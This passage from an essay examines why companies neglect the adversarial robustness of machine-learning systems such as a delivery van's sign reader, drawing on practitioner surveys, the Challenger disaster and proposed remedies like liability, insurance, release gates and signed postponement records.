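Customers rarely ask for robustness. Several of Mink's interviewees said clients or managers set project requirements and probably knew nothing about adversarial attacks. One, at a defence contractor, had to persuade data suppliers that the attacks were real. Another had taken security courses only because big clients wanted the certificates, and the researchers knew of no certificate that covered adversarial machine learning.

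A buyer who does care about robustness can't easily tell whether a product has it. Suppose a second check adds $600 to the cost of a van, and a fleet operator would pay $1,000 extra for one that worked. If the operator can't test the check and thinks only half of the makers who advertise one are telling the truth, it will offer at most $500 extra. An honest maker then loses $100 on every van and has a reason to leave the check out. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars.

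Accuracy on ordinary inputs is much easier to measure and advertise than robustness. When Bieringer and colleagues asked people which goals were on their companies' checklists for AI, 13 of 14 listed performance and 6 listed security. Teams then test what they are judged on. One of Mink's interviewees did challenge his colleagues to break his models and promised a treat to anyone who succeeded. People typing in odd values by hand will find some faults, but are unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that an attacker would use.

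### Accuracy, computing and launch dates

Most hardened models lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs, and not every customer will accept that. An analyst in Mink's study thought a bank would refuse because lower accuracy would lose it money. Another interviewee thought customers would agree if the project would otherwise collapse.

Driverless vehicle testers also told Liao and colleagues that adversarial training takes a lot of computing and can slow a system's reactions. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly criticises adversarial training and certified defences, and adds that they protect only against specific attacks. Adversarial training does require more computing during training, but the hardened model runs as fast as an ordinary model of the same size. The delay comes from using a larger model, or from a method such as randomized smoothing that runs the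 model on many copies of each image. A map check avoids both the extra training and these delays, but it needs an up-to-date map.

Teams can lack the time to build defences even when they have enough computing power. One of Mink's interviewees said that projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals", which left no time or energy for defences. Another would have needed time just to learn what the defences were. The defence contractor's employee estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, at a total cost of millions of dollars a year.

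Weaknesses discovered late are especially disruptive in machine learning. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines, but Musser and colleagues point out that repairing a model may mean retraining it, at considerable expense and with some risk of making it worse at its normal job. The team then has to repeat earlier tests. A weakness that would have been easy to address during design can therefore threaten the launch date if an engineer finds it in the last month.

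### Nobody's job

In many companies, the person who could have built a defence thought it was somebody else's job. When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting the models, interviewees named the security staff, the web developers and the owner of the company. One said that where he had worked, nobody cared. A manager at a bank had never worked on a project with the security team and said the two groups lived in different worlds.

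In the Microsoft interviews, many security staff expected popular machine-learning libraries to resist attacks already, because large companies had published them. Organisations that rented models over the internet expected the provider to have made them robust. A van company and its supplier could easily each assume that the other had made the model robust.

### Injuries to outsiders

The cyclist did not buy the van or have any say in its design, and her injury costs the company little unless she can make it pay. This can distort a decision about safety. The cross-check in the earlier example was worth fitting because it cost $3 million a year and prevented $4 million of harm. But if the manufacturer expects to pay for only half of that harm, because some victims never find out why the vehicle failed and others settle cheaply, the check saves it only $2 million, which is less than the check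 costs. The manufacturer would gain from fitting the check only if it expected to pay for more than three-quarters of the harm.

This explanation comes from economics, and the interviews support it only modestly. The organisations Microsoft interviewed worried about client data and stolen algorithms, losses that would fall largely on themselves or their customers. But these organisations did not make vehicles, and a car maker risks at least its reputation when one of its products injures a stranger.

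### When managers overrule engineers

The loss of the US space shuttle *Challenger* is a well-documented case of a manufacturer overruling its engineers. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. NASA managers objected. A senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company's managers then reversed the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

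The decision to launch Challenger resembles the one in the stop sign case, although there was no attacker. Thiokol had known for years that hot gas could damage the seals, but earlier flights had survived the damage, which made it look tolerable. The engineers also had limited data on cold launches, so they could show there was a danger but not that the seals would fail. According to the presidential commission, they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. An engineer who has fooled a model but never tested the whole van is in much the same position.

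In 2023 the Washington Post reported, citing former employees, that Tesla engineers had tried to stop Elon Musk from removing radar from the company's cars because they feared that rain or bright sunlight could blind the cameras. Musk had argued publicly that cameras were more precise than radar, and that improving them was better than combining two sensors that might give conflicting readings. An executive who overrules engineers may therefore have a technical reason, and a single crash won't settle who was right.

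### Neglect or sensible ranking?

A development team that does nothing about adversarial inputs may be neglecting a danger, or it may have sensibly given a rare threat lower priority than more common failures. The studies of practitioners contain evidence for both.

Liao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that teams who put robustness off are ranking risks sensibly. In replies to their follow-up questions, 59 percent asked for more varied rare scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out in a blizzard, while 26 percent raised attacks. Academics gave 84 percent of the replies about attacks. The published percentages fit a total of 73 replies, which would mean that 23 replies from industry asked for more rare scenarios and only 3 raised attacks. Industry respondents may have asked for rare scenarios more often because they test vehicles and know what goes wrong most often.

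The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues partly supports teams that put robustness off. It found that all six attacks it covered were possible in practice, but that researchers often assumed too capable an attacker, such as one with an unrealistic number of attempts on the model. Many companies give outsiders no access to their models. This is less reassuring for a van maker, because anyone can print a sign for the van's sign reader to see, and an attacker can practise on a free model at home.

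A team can't rank a danger it has never heard of. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises a survey of practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues. Almost two-thirds of the practitioners thought security important or very important, yet 24 percent of them had not heard of any of the common attacks. Some who knew of the attacks had misunderstood them. One of Mink's interviewees worked for a company that let customers send inputs to its models over the internet. He believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's systems, but any customer could have tried an adversarial input.

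Developers can also know about a weakness and still neglect it, as they did in the stop sign case. An investigator would need a company's records from before the injury to tell which explanation fits it.

| Record | If managers ranked the risk | If managers neglected it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | An entry with an estimated attack rate and cost | No entry, or a label such as "low" with no reason |
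| Tests | Somebody tried the attack on the whole vehicle | Nobody went beyond the model |
| Road data | Engineers checked why vehicles missed signs | Nobody looked |
| Budget | The money went to commoner dangers | The money went to new features |
| Calendar | A date for looking at the decision again | No date, or one that passed unnoticed |

The defence that other dangers rank higher also depends on the fix. Managers could fairly rank hardening the model below work on snow and darkness, because hardening would help only against attacks. A map check would help with both attacked signs and signs hidden by snow, so it belongs near the top whether the team is ranking attacks or ordinary dangers. In the stop sign case, the managers' stated reason for the delay was the launch date. They would have a much better defence if they had put the engineer to work on a more common danger instead.

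### Does pressure excuse the engineer?

An engineer who stayed silent about a weakness might say that pressure at work left no reasonable way to speak up, and that nobody deserves blame for failing to do what they could not reasonably do.

Some engineers are under pressure to do work they object to. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. Many respondents said they needed the money or had families to support. Engineers on US work visas might have to leave the country if they did not find another job quickly. A manager threatened to fire one engineer if he did not do the work he had objected to, and a director told another that his career in the aid sector was more or less over. Because people with concerns chose to take part, the study can't show how common such treatment is.

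Silence seems to be common too. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social effects of a project at their current company, and most said they would ignore the problem if work put them in a compromising position. Silence isn't right just because most people would choose it, and developers may not act as they predict.

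Some of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed also raised concerns successfully. One, who worked on hospital software, believed that a rushed update would endanger patients. He refused to do the work and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered whether the update was needed. Another reported a possible fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, and the company investigated at once and found a data entry error. Widder and colleagues found that engineers could resolve a concern about a bug more easily than one about a product's purpose. A sign reader's failure to detect signs is closer to a bug, so an engineer who reports it has some reason to expect managers to listen, at least until the fix threatens the schedule.

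Pressure therefore excuses some failures better than others. It is a good excuse for not resigning, and a fair one for an engineer with a family and a work visa who did not go to the regulator. It is a poor excuse for leaving the weakness out of a test report, because recording it takes an hour and is part of the job. It is weakest as an excuse for writing that the van had passed a test it had failed. The engineer in the stop sign case reported the weakness, so they need an excuse only for any later silence.

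### Does the blame move to the managers?

If pressure partly excuses the engineer, the blame may pass to the managers who applied it, since they set the deadline and could have moved it. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) supports this view, arguing that individual engineers usually have little power to change a company's strategy, and that those who protest often resign or lose their place while the project continues. Executives can also prevent objections by keeping engineers from learning what their work is for.

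However, the managers' blame does not depend on the engineer's excuse. They would be just as much at fault for launching an unsafe van if the engineer had been financially secure and free to leave. Pressure on the engineer does affect their blame when it stops a warning from reaching them. Managers who punish bad news can't plead that nobody told them, because their own conduct kept them ignorant. They would have a better defence if an engineer with nothing to fear had kept quiet out of indifference.

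Managers are also under pressure from directors, investors and competitors. That pressure might partly excuse a middle manager who asked for more time and did not get it. It is a much weaker excuse for someone who had the engineer's report and the authority to delay the launch.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Liability is meant to make companies pay for harm to outsiders, and there is some evidence that companies respond to expected losses. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, organisations that had experienced or expected attacks had more protective measures in place. This is only a correlation, however, and some of the measures were as simple as documentation. Musser and colleagues observe that US courts almost never reach a clear ruling on liability for security failings, so companies get only a weak signal. Claims for physical injury face fewer obstacles because the injured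 person has an obvious loss.

The Kia and Hyundai thefts suggest that a specific rule can work better than the general threat of a lawsuit. The companies fitted immobilisers in Canada and the European Union, where the law required them. In the United States, victims could sue but the law did not require immobilisers, and the companies left them out. This is only one comparison, but the companies and the technology were the same.

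Insurers could charge less for a van with a second check, or refuse to cover one without it. To set the price, they need to know how often attacks cause crashes, but nobody has that figure. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that insurance against ordinary cyberattacks had so far done little to improve companies' security. Musser and colleagues recommend that companies share information about attacks through a trusted channel, which might eventually give insurers the data they need.

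Microsoft's experience with ordinary software is the best evidence for building release gates (checks a product must pass before it can ship) into development. After a computer worm hit its products in 2001, the company stopped writing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, then added security work to every stage of development. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, report that the number of known vulnerabilities fell by 45 percent from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91 percent between two versions of a database product. Other changes between versions may explain part of the fall.

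A gate for adversarial inputs would be harder to design. If a van stops correctly in all 100 test runs with altered signs, its true failure rate on those signs could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The test also doesn't measure how the van responds to a new pattern. Managers can bypass a gate, too. Before the *Challenger* launch, NASA wanted Thiokol's recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so his superior signed instead. A gate would be harder to evade if anyone who overrode it had to explain the decision to the board.

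Giving robustness a named owner would directly address the confusion that Mink and colleagues found. Only one of their 21 interviewees had a dedicated team for these attacks, and he worked for a defence contractor that was attacked often, so it is hard to tell whether having an owner led to the defences or the attacks led to both. The owner would also need a budget and access to both the security and machine-learning teams, since a job title alone is unlikely to help. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), who surveyed programmers around the world for *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, warn that a company may claim to put secure development first without supporting it. Musser and colleagues also caution against handing security to a separate team, because the people who build the model make many of the choices that weaken its security.

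The easiest remedy is to require managers to sign a written reason, with an expiry date, for every fix they postpone. The evidence for it is indirect. One of Widder's interviewees proposed limiting an app that tracked workers' locations. His manager agreed that the tracking was a problem but refused to approve the change, saying it was too much work. That reason is easier to give in conversation than in a signed record. The main obstacle is that lawyers may advise managers to write nothing down because a jury might later read the record, as one did in the Ford Pinto case. Regulators could remove that option by making the record compulsory.

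In the stop sign case, the managers would have had to write that a printed pattern could keep the van from detecting a stop sign, and that they were postponing the fix because of the launch date. Once the product launched, that reason would no longer have applied, and someone would have had to sign a new one every month.
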